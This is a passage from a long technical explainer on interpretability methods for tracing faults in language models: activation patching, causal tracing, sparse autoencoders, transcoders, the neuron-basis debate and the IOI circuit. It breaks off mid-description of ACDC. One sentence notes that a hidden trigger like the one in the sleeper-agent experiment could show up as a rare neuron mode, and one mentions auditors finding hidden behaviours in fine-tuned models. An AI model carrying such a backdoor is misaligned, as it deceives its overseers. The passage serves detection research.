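3. Run it on the failing prompt again, but overwrite one activation, or one group of them, with the saved values. Let the rest of the model compute from there.
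4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two prompts the patch closed.
5. Repeat for every layer, position or component of interest.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a normalised score for the fourth step:

recovery = (LD patched − LD failing) / (LD working − LD failing),

where LD is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the behaviour of the working prompt. In the invented example the denominator is 3 − (−2) = 5, so a patch that raises the logit difference from −2 to 1.5 has a recovery of 3.5/5, or 0.70.

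The table gives invented results for all 12 layers. The first three columns of figures come from patching the whole residual stream after each layer, either at the disease word or at the last word of the prompt. The final column comes from patching only what each layer's neurons add at the disease word.

| Layer | LD, stream at disease word | Recovery, stream at disease word | Recovery, stream at last word | Recovery, neurons at disease word |
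|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 9 | −1.8 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 11 | −2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | −2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

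The perfect scores at the top of the disease-word column are expected, since patching the stream there after layer 1 is almost the same as typing "diabetes". The layers where the score falls are more informative. Nearly everything that separates the two answers is at the disease word up to layer 5 and at the last word by layer 9. Only attention heads move information between positions, so those in layers 6 to 8 must have moved it. The neurons that matter most at the disease word are in layers 3 to 5. A reasonable hypothesis is that these layers turn the name of the disease into a level of risk, which the heads then carry to the last word. A lens showing "low" at the word "asthma" after layer 5 would support this hypothesis. If "low" appeared only at the last word, and only after layer 8, the heads might instead have carried the disease's name, which later layers then converted into a level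 of risk.

Patching finds the layers that handle the difference between two prompts, whether they handle it correctly or not, so the table does not show that layers 3 to 5 contain a mistake. A model that had learned a sound rule about two diseases would give the same pattern. A second pair of prompts can narrow this down. If the model answers correctly when the notes describe asthma in other words, both prompts can describe the same patient and differ only in wording. That difference is closer to the fault.

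Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream, and moving to smaller ones, like single heads or neurons. The last stage is path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component. It can show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head, and it leads into the study of circuits.

### Causal tracing and the search for stored facts

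The best-known early use of patching on a language model was a search for where it recalls facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, instead of writing a second prompt, added random noise to the numbers representing the subject. The noise had three times the normal spread of those numbers. They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The neuron blocks that did this best were in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts there, and they used the result to choose which layer to edit.

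Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the subject with noise and restored five neighbouring neuron blocks at a time, they too found a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak no longer stood out. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did across the different numbers of layers they restored. Restoring several layers together also gave a sharper peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone.

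They do not dismiss the original finding, and in some arithmetic tasks on another model, replacing words gave a sharper result than adding noise. But they suspect that noise puts the model into a state that no real text would produce. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified a head in the first layer that helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, this head largely stopped doing so, and on two of three measures it appeared to harm the answer. Replacing one name with the other caused no such reversal.

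Any intervention of this kind can produce unnatural activations. Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros or with an average over many texts. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and an average is somewhat better. Heimersheim and Nanda also mention that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. For these reasons, both guides recommend taking the replacement activations from a second real prompt where one is available.

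The idea that recall happens at the subject's last token has held up better than the idea that it peaks sharply at a particular depth. The review of the Jacobian lens describes the process as fairly well understood. At the word "Jordan", the model combines the current word with the previous one, "Michael", and its neurons then work like a database lookup. They retrieve both "basketball" and "Chicago" before the model has processed which fact is required. A later head then selects the relevant one. This suggests that recall has several stages, so an experiment that identifies a single layer captures only part of it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that, in localisation generally, a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

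### The number of runs, and a shortcut

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the cost depends on how finely the investigator divides it. These are the numbers for one pair of 12-token prompts in a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, leaving out the two initial runs:

| What the investigator patches | Runs |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, each layer at all positions together | 12 |
| Residual stream, each layer and position | 144 |
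| Attention heads, each at all positions together | 144 |
| Attention heads, each at each position | 1,728 |
| Neurons, each at each position | 442,368 |

A single pair of prompts is seldom enough. Zhang and Nanda averaged their results for the name task over 500 prompts, so one sweep of GPT-2 small's heads requires 72,000 patched runs. A sweep of every neuron at every position would take more than 44 million runs for 100 pairs.

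Attribution patching estimates all these effects from three passes per pair. The program runs each prompt once, then makes one backward pass on the failing prompt, which gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to every activation at the same time. For an activation a, the estimated effect of a patch is

(a working − a failing) × ∂LD/∂a.

This treats the rest of the network as linear. The estimate is good when the two activations are close together or the network's response between them is roughly linear, but it can be very poor otherwise.

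When an attention head chooses between two earlier positions, the share of its attention that goes to the first is σ(x), where σ is the S-shaped curve that causes vanishing gradients and x is the first position's match score minus the second's. If x is −6 on the failing prompt and 6 on the working one, the true share rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of 0.995. But the curve is almost flat at −6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03, and would rank a decisive head near the bottom. The estimate can also be too high. If x moves from 0 to 6, the estimate is 1.5 and the true change is about 0.5.

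The loss of accuracy therefore varies between components, and an average would hide the worst cases. Investigators can check the highest-ranked components with real patches, which removes false alarms but does not recover components wrongly ranked low. Measuring the slope at several points between the two runs reduces the error but takes more passes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend attribution patching to speed up the search in large models, where a full sweep may take too much compute to run.

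### Effects that patching hides or exaggerates

A low recovery score does not rule out a component as a cause of the wrong answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people without training in them, explains that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information must be elsewhere, but this is true only if one component can correct the answer on its own. Suppose the model needs both A and B to reach the right answer. Restoring only A on the failing prompt leaves the output unchanged because B is still wrong, and restoring only B fails for the same reason.

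In the opposite experiment, the investigator copies activations from the failing prompt into the working one and looks for patches that break the correct answer. This would find both A and B, because breaking either is enough. But if either A or B can produce the answer by itself, this version finds neither, whereas restoring either of them works. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring an answer shows that the patched activations were sufficient, and breaking one shows that they were necessary, in both cases only for the chosen prompts.

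Real models do contain such alternatives. In the name task, when researchers switch off one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, backup heads that are normally inactive take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that really adds 1.0 to the logit difference would then appear to add 0.3. An effect of that size is usually still visible, but a fixed cut-off for importance could exclude the head. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the logit difference, their sweep found only one of the three main name-copying heads, whichever way they corrupted the prompt. They think finding the whole circuit required path patching and extensive inspection by hand.

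High scores can also mislead, because the model strongly prefers the wrong answer on the failing prompt, and a patch that simply damages the model will weaken that preference and raise the score. In the invented example, a patch that left the model with no preference between "high" and "low" would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.40, the same as layer 7 at the disease word. The investigator can look at the two logits separately to see whether "high" rose or "low" merely fell. Measuring probabilities instead creates a different distortion, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

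A sweep that patches one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. If head A feeds head B, patching A lets B recompute its output, and patching B leaves A unchanged, so neither run shows what B would contribute if both were patched. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show what this can hide in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Let a and b be the outputs of the two heads, let a₀ be A's normal output, and suppose that B, when unpatched, always outputs b = ma + c. The term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is then zero in every run of the sweep. Explanations with and without this term fit the results equally well but make different predictions when both heads are patched. If the possible explanations are all the polynomials of degree three or less, single patches cannot test 30% of the dimensions of that space with two components, or 71.4% with five.

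These figures apply to idealised connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches never hid an interaction completely, but in 171 of the runs the interaction was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both places at once. They then ran the missing combinations on two connected heads from the name task. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat with 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. The simple measurement therefore carried over well, at least for that pair of heads, though they call this result exploratory.

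The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that tell the two people apart, but not those that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer should be a country. In the asthma example, both patients have pneumonia, so patching can't find any component that responds to pneumonia alone, even if the faulty rule depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest searching with prompts that differ narrowly, then confirming the result on a much wider range. To confirm it, the investigator replaces the activations of everything outside the suspected components and checks whether the behaviour remains. If the model still answers "low" for asthma patients of different ages, in differently worded notes and with other illnesses, the suspected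 components probably carry most of the rule. If the answer changes, the sweep has missed something that the original pair of prompts kept constant.

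## Breaking a layer into parts a person can read

In the invented asthma example, patching pointed to the neurons in layers 3 to 5 at the disease word. Those layers contain 9,216 neurons, and a person can't see from a list of their activations how the model gets from "asthma" to "low". The investigator next has to divide the layers into parts whose meaning a person can state. These parts can be the neurons themselves or features, which are patterns across many neurons that a second network learns to pick out. From about 2023 many researchers worked with features because individual neurons seemed to make little sense. Several studies published in 2026 argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

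### Neurons that respond to several things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, pick out those that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to a single visual feature, such as the colour red or a curve facing left. But many real neurons look polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

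Polysemantic neurons make a fault harder to locate. Suppose a neuron in layer 4 of the asthma model activates on the names of lung diseases and also on cricket scores. Switching it off might correct the answers about asthma, but it would also change what the model writes about cricket. The investigator also could not tell from a high activation on an unfamiliar text whether a lung disease or a cricket score had caused it.

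Early attempts to score neurons for interpretability gave discouraging results. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay published by Goodfire. Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a small one-layer language model 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

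The leading explanation was superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations instead of its own neuron. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, illustrates this with two neurons that store five concepts, among them dog, apple and heart. The concepts can be pictured as five directions, 72 degrees apart, with each neuron's activation measured from its average so that it can be negative. A later layer tests for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers that define the concept's direction and adding the results.

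| Concept present | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for dog | Reading for apple | Reading for heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Apple | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Heart | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19, 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

A later neuron that ignores readings of 0.31 or less gets the right answer whenever only one concept is present. When dog and heart occur together, it wrongly detects an apple. The harm from such errors depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the five is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in 30% of inputs, the figure is 57%. Superposition is therefore practical for features that are absent from most inputs, and most things people write about are absent from most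 texts. To study this, Anthropic researchers built a toy network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others. The simplest is that features may point in directions that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. If a network stores dog as (0.71, 0.71) and car as (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the network has as many neurons as features. A network might also represent a feature in a way that no single direction captures, or it might combine parts without having separate features at all. An investigator who finds a polysemantic neuron does not know which of these is the cause, and a method designed for one may not suit another.

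### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its training uses no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance what the features should be. It computes

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where h is the layer's list of activations and f is a much longer list, with one number per feature, most of them zero. ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h from f. Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

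loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes the SAE towards short descriptions. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Take the two-neuron example again, with activations of 0.31 and 0.95 and with λ = 0.1. The table compares four ways of describing them.

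| Description | Reconstruction error | Total feature activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing active | 1.0000 | 0.00 | 1.0000 |
| Dog 1.62 and heart 1.62 | 0.0000 | 3.24 | 0.3236 |
| Apple 1.00 | 0.0000 | 1.00 | 0.1000 |
| Apple 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |

Dog and heart together rebuild the activations perfectly, but apple alone does so with less than a third of the penalty. The loss is lowest with apple at 0.95, slightly below its true strength. The penalty therefore makes an SAE underestimate how active its features are. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

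Short descriptions can also be wrong. When dog and heart are both present at strength 1, the correct description has a loss of 0.2. Describing the same activations as apple at strength 0.62 gives a loss of about 0.06, so training favours the false answer. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room between directions, but training still favours the description with the lowest loss, even if it is wrong.

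After training, people or a language model look at the texts that activate each feature and write a description of it. They can test the description by artificially turning the feature up. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* reports that this changes the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that the features are largely the same from one model to another. If the asthma model had a feature for "asthma", the investigator could switch it off and see whether the answer changed from "low" to "high", without affecting how the model handles cricket scores.

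### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a set of activations contains, but not how a layer computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It takes the input x to a block of neurons, passes it through a wide set of features, and predicts what the block will add to the residual stream:

ŷ = W_d ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Here MLP(x) is the output of the real block. The transcoder has the same general form as the block it replaces, but it has many more units, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any one token.

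This form helps trace a fault because each feature has one direction it reads and one it adds. The strength of the direct connection from a feature in layer 3 to a feature in layer 5 is the sum of the products when the first feature's output direction is multiplied, number by number, by the second's input direction. If the strength is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 2, it contributes 1 to the later feature's total, ignoring the rescaling between layers. An SAE does not give the connection strength so simply, because the real neurons lie between its features in one layer and those in the next.

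Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, shows what a single unit looks like. One of its pages describes feature 1591 of a 16,000-feature transcoder for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. A language model wrote two descriptions of the feature by different methods: "words and phrases associated with expertise and research", and "expert opinions and research". The descriptions are similar, but they would lead to different guesses about whether the feature would activate on a text that uses research vocabulary without citing anybody's opinion. Each description is a hypothesis that an investigator has to test before relying on it.

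### Sizes and costs

Researchers first showed in 2024 that SAEs could work on large commercial models. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Within weeks, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features that they had trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

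Each feature uses one direction to read the activations and another to rebuild them, so an SAE with F features for a stream of d numbers has about 2Fd parameters. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, a modest dictionary of 16,384 features has about 25 million parameters. One dictionary for each of the 12 layers brings the total to 302 million, more than twice as many as the model has. The investigator also has to run the model on a great deal of text to collect activations for training. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

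An outsider can often use a dictionary that somebody else has trained instead of training one. By 2026 Neuronpedia listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and two sizes of Olmo 3, as well as Qwen Scope, which Alibaba produced for its own models. But a published dictionary fits only the model and layer it was trained on. A company that finds a fault in a model it has fine-tuned may need to train a new dictionary, or at least check that the old one still fits.

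### What a dictionary misses or distorts

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so their features may miss up to 35%. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's version, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth as much computation. If the cause of a fault lies in the unexplained part, searching the features won't find it.

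Barez and colleagues list dead, duplicated, absorbed, split and unstable features among the other known failures of SAEs. A dead feature never becomes active. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and about 65% in the largest, where only around 12 million of the 34 million features were ever active. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training method, and only 7% of the features in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead.

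Splitting happens when a bigger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A small dictionary for the asthma model might have one feature for lung disease, while a larger one might have separate features for asthma, pneumonia and bronchitis. Anthropic compares the number of features to a knob that sets the resolution, from a coarse view that is easier to understand to a finer one that shows subtler properties. This is convenient for exploring a model, but which feature appears to carry a fault depends partly on the dictionary size the investigator chose.

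Absorption is harder to notice. Every text about asthma is also about lung disease, so a model may represent it with two directions, one for each idea. If both have strength 1 and they are at right angles, an SAE that reports two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "asthma" feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same activations with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to merge them, and the "lung disease" feature then does not activate on asthma, though it still activates on other lung diseases. If an investigator switched that feature off to see whether the faulty rule depended on lung disease in general, the test would leave out asthma, the disease that matters here.

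Two SAEs can also disagree because they started from different random numbers. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. The remaining features may still describe something real, since there may be several good ways to divide up the same activations, but they are poor evidence that the model itself uses those units. High scores on the usual summary measures don't prove that it does either. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and found that the scores were often too similar to those for trained transformers to distinguish the two.

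### Cammarata's case for neurons

Neurons avoid these defects because they are part of the model, stay the same however often anyone looks at them, and leave no reconstruction error when switched off. But people may not be able to understand them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description using neurons needs no more active units than one using SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour.

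Cammarata goes further, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah. Much of it concerned InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames faults in the model's design, which made its later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. Where a large version had many neurons for specific kinds of car, a small one had a single neuron for cars. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, which would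 have made the small versions the most confusing.

The cat-and-car neuron has a similar explanation. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. Cammarata also revisits another well-known example, in which InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs so that later neurons could recover it. No later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

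For language models the headline figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It counts "poles" instead of neurons, because of how neurons work in recent models. A neuron in GPT-2 small takes one weighted sum of the stream. A neuron in Qwen3-32B takes two and multiplies them after passing one, the gate, through a curve σ:

a = σ(g·h) × (u·h).

If the gate's total is 4, the curve returns about 3.9. A second total of 3 then gives an activation of about 12, and a second total of −3 gives about −12. If the gate's total is −4, the activation stays within about 0.2 of zero for both of those second totals. The same neuron can therefore fire strongly in two opposite directions, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4%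 remain unexplained. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The share of neurons classed as polysemantic depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look polysemantic developed step by step during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who watched it develop would count one job, though the finished neuron might seem to have two unrelated ones. The share also depends on how many weak activations the count includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat".

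Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against treating the 90% as a precise measurement. The figure is a judgement by people who believe that neurons are readable, and it is not directly comparable with the 2023 scores, which used other models and tests. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size. In late November 2026, the research group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, announced a labelling study that will test the figure independently.

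### Strong activations and the roles behind them

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies more on measurement and less on judgement. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few experts, while one shared expert processes every token. For every token and layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. An investigator who wants to explain one answer can therefore start with a small share of the activations. The result does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a different set was kept for each token.

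The loss rose by 2.9% on average, but it may have risen more in rare cases. If the loss was 2.0 before the cut, it rose by 0.058. Spread evenly across tokens, that rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%, which few users would notice. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall to about a three-hundredth of its former value. Anyone investigating an unusual failure should therefore repeat the cut on the failing prompt and check that the failure still occurs.

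inneratom-ai found that the figure of 92.2% also flatters the model somewhat, because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. Once its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all of them together brings the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss. The group tested 23 open models and found that the share needed falls with size in each family of ordinary models, though the number of neurons does not. It also asked why neurons in experts look so selective. In two models that use experts, sorting the tokens into groups with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did, so much of the tidiness came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

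To describe what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues looked at a neuron's connections as well as the texts that activate it. For each text, they traced which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons it affected. They grouped texts with similar connections into what they call modes. Two texts with nothing obvious in common fall into the same mode if the model handles them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the others had only a few. AI agents could also write descriptions that predicted when a neuron would fire. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

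Modes are more useful than a list of texts for finding faults, because a fault lies in what the model does with an input. Minor modes may deserve more attention than their small average effect suggests. One neuron in the study deals mostly with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A hidden trigger, like the year 2024 in the sleeper agent experiment, could similarly appear as an unusual use of a neuron whose main use is harmless.

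### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, independently of Goodfire. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap translated that list into words with the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's method for estimating which tokens a change in the stream will make more likely. They then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

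One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the difference between a neuron's inputs and its effect on the output. It makes "John" more likely both when a prompt asks about a well-known password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the inputs that make it fire, the neuron is clearly polysemantic. An automatic description of when it fires did not mention the name "John".

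In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is somewhat surprising, because Belrose and colleagues had attributed the logit lens's failures to a model representing the same thing differently at different depths. If the meaning is stable, an investigator can compare neurons in layer 3 with neurons in layer 5 without first translating between them.

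The 1% figure depends on the quality of the lens. The lens can only name concepts that fit into a single token, so an unrelated concept that it could not name might go uncounted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add enough noise to corrupt the average on which the lens is based, and they offer an improved version. The result is also narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could fire on any number of unrelated inputs and still be consistent with it, provided that what the neuron adds makes sense each time.

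### Readable neurons and explained behaviours

Cammarata's essay ran to 26,000 words and drew excited reactions, including one that called it a major moment in the history of science. *Media Monitor* also reports objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

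Three weeks later, the measurements by Tigges and colleagues answered part of Potts's first complaint, at least for one model, but they do less to answer the second. Nanda's view fits a change of direction that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving particular problems directly. Someone who already doubts that a complete account of a network is possible, or that safety work needs one, has less reason to care that its smallest parts are tidy.

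Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both can be true. The 90% is the share of poles that somebody can describe, one at a time. A person could describe nearly every pole and still be unable to explain the model's behaviour, just as a person can know what nearly every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits them to.

The evidence about behaviour is much thinner. The 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues identified control one point of grammar. Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts and found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a person could read how a model recalls a fact but might not find a fault in one place, since a wrong fact might involve dozens of legible neurons that each have little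 effect alone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which comes closer to locating a real fault.

Neurons also make up only part of a transformer. A fault in the attention heads, or in what the residual stream carries, may not show up as a strange neuron. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, thinks researchers will need more than one tool. He considers the neuron blocks already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects other methods to be used for attention and the residual stream. One such method is to look for small groups of directions. Researchers using it on an image model found that "rabbit" occupies several directions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, where an SAE would look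 for a single direction.

The texts used to test these methods also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but compares it with the field's original aims of explaining harmful behaviour that nobody expected and predicting it in future models. A low average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such behaviour. The author also regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether the findings hold for commercial models with secret designs, although Anthropic and OpenAI could check this internally.

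Even a complete set of correct descriptions can leave a fault unexplained. An investigator of the asthma model might find a neuron in layer 3 that responds to asthma and another in layer 5 that adds "low risk" to the stream, each with a single clear function. A model that gave the right answer could contain both neurons, because the mistake is in the connection between them.

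## Tracing the steps from input to error

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces one behaviour, so it shows how the readable parts are linked. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began describing image networks as readable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers soon tried the same with language models, at first by hand.

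### A circuit found by hand

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small performs the name task mentioned earlier, indirect object identification (IOI). To complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model has to detect that one name appears twice and choose the other. Wang's team found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this work, and sorted them into seven groups.

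| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record which word came before |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find that record, which gives another sign of repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read the signs of repetition and turn the name movers away from "John" |
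| Name movers | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the main name movers stop working |

The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the answer. The replacement activations came from prompts with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. By patching each head's direct path to the output, they found the name movers and the negative name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Working further back, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads, and finally the previous-token heads. They discovered the backup heads when they switched off the main name movers.

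With such a map, an investigator who saw the model answer "John" could check the links in order. The duplicate-token heads might have failed to detect the repetition, or the S-inhibition heads might have received the signal and failed to pass it on. But few behaviours have a map like this. Besides IOI, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) gives three examples of circuits that researchers found by hand: one for repeating earlier sequences, one for choosing a later year after "The war lasted from 1812 to 18", and one for completing a Python function's documentation.

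### Removing connections one at a time

Automatic methods treat the model as a graph. For GPT-2 small, the nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 blocks of neurons, the token input and the output. Each edge connects one node's output, which is added to the residual stream, to an input of a later node. A head has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values. In the last layer, each input can have edges from 144 earlier nodes, so that layer's 12 heads have 12 × 3 × 144 = 5,184 incoming edges. The whole graph has about 32,000 edges.

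ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes these edges one at a time. It needs a set of working prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ:

1. Start with the whole graph and the edges that lead into the output.
2. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
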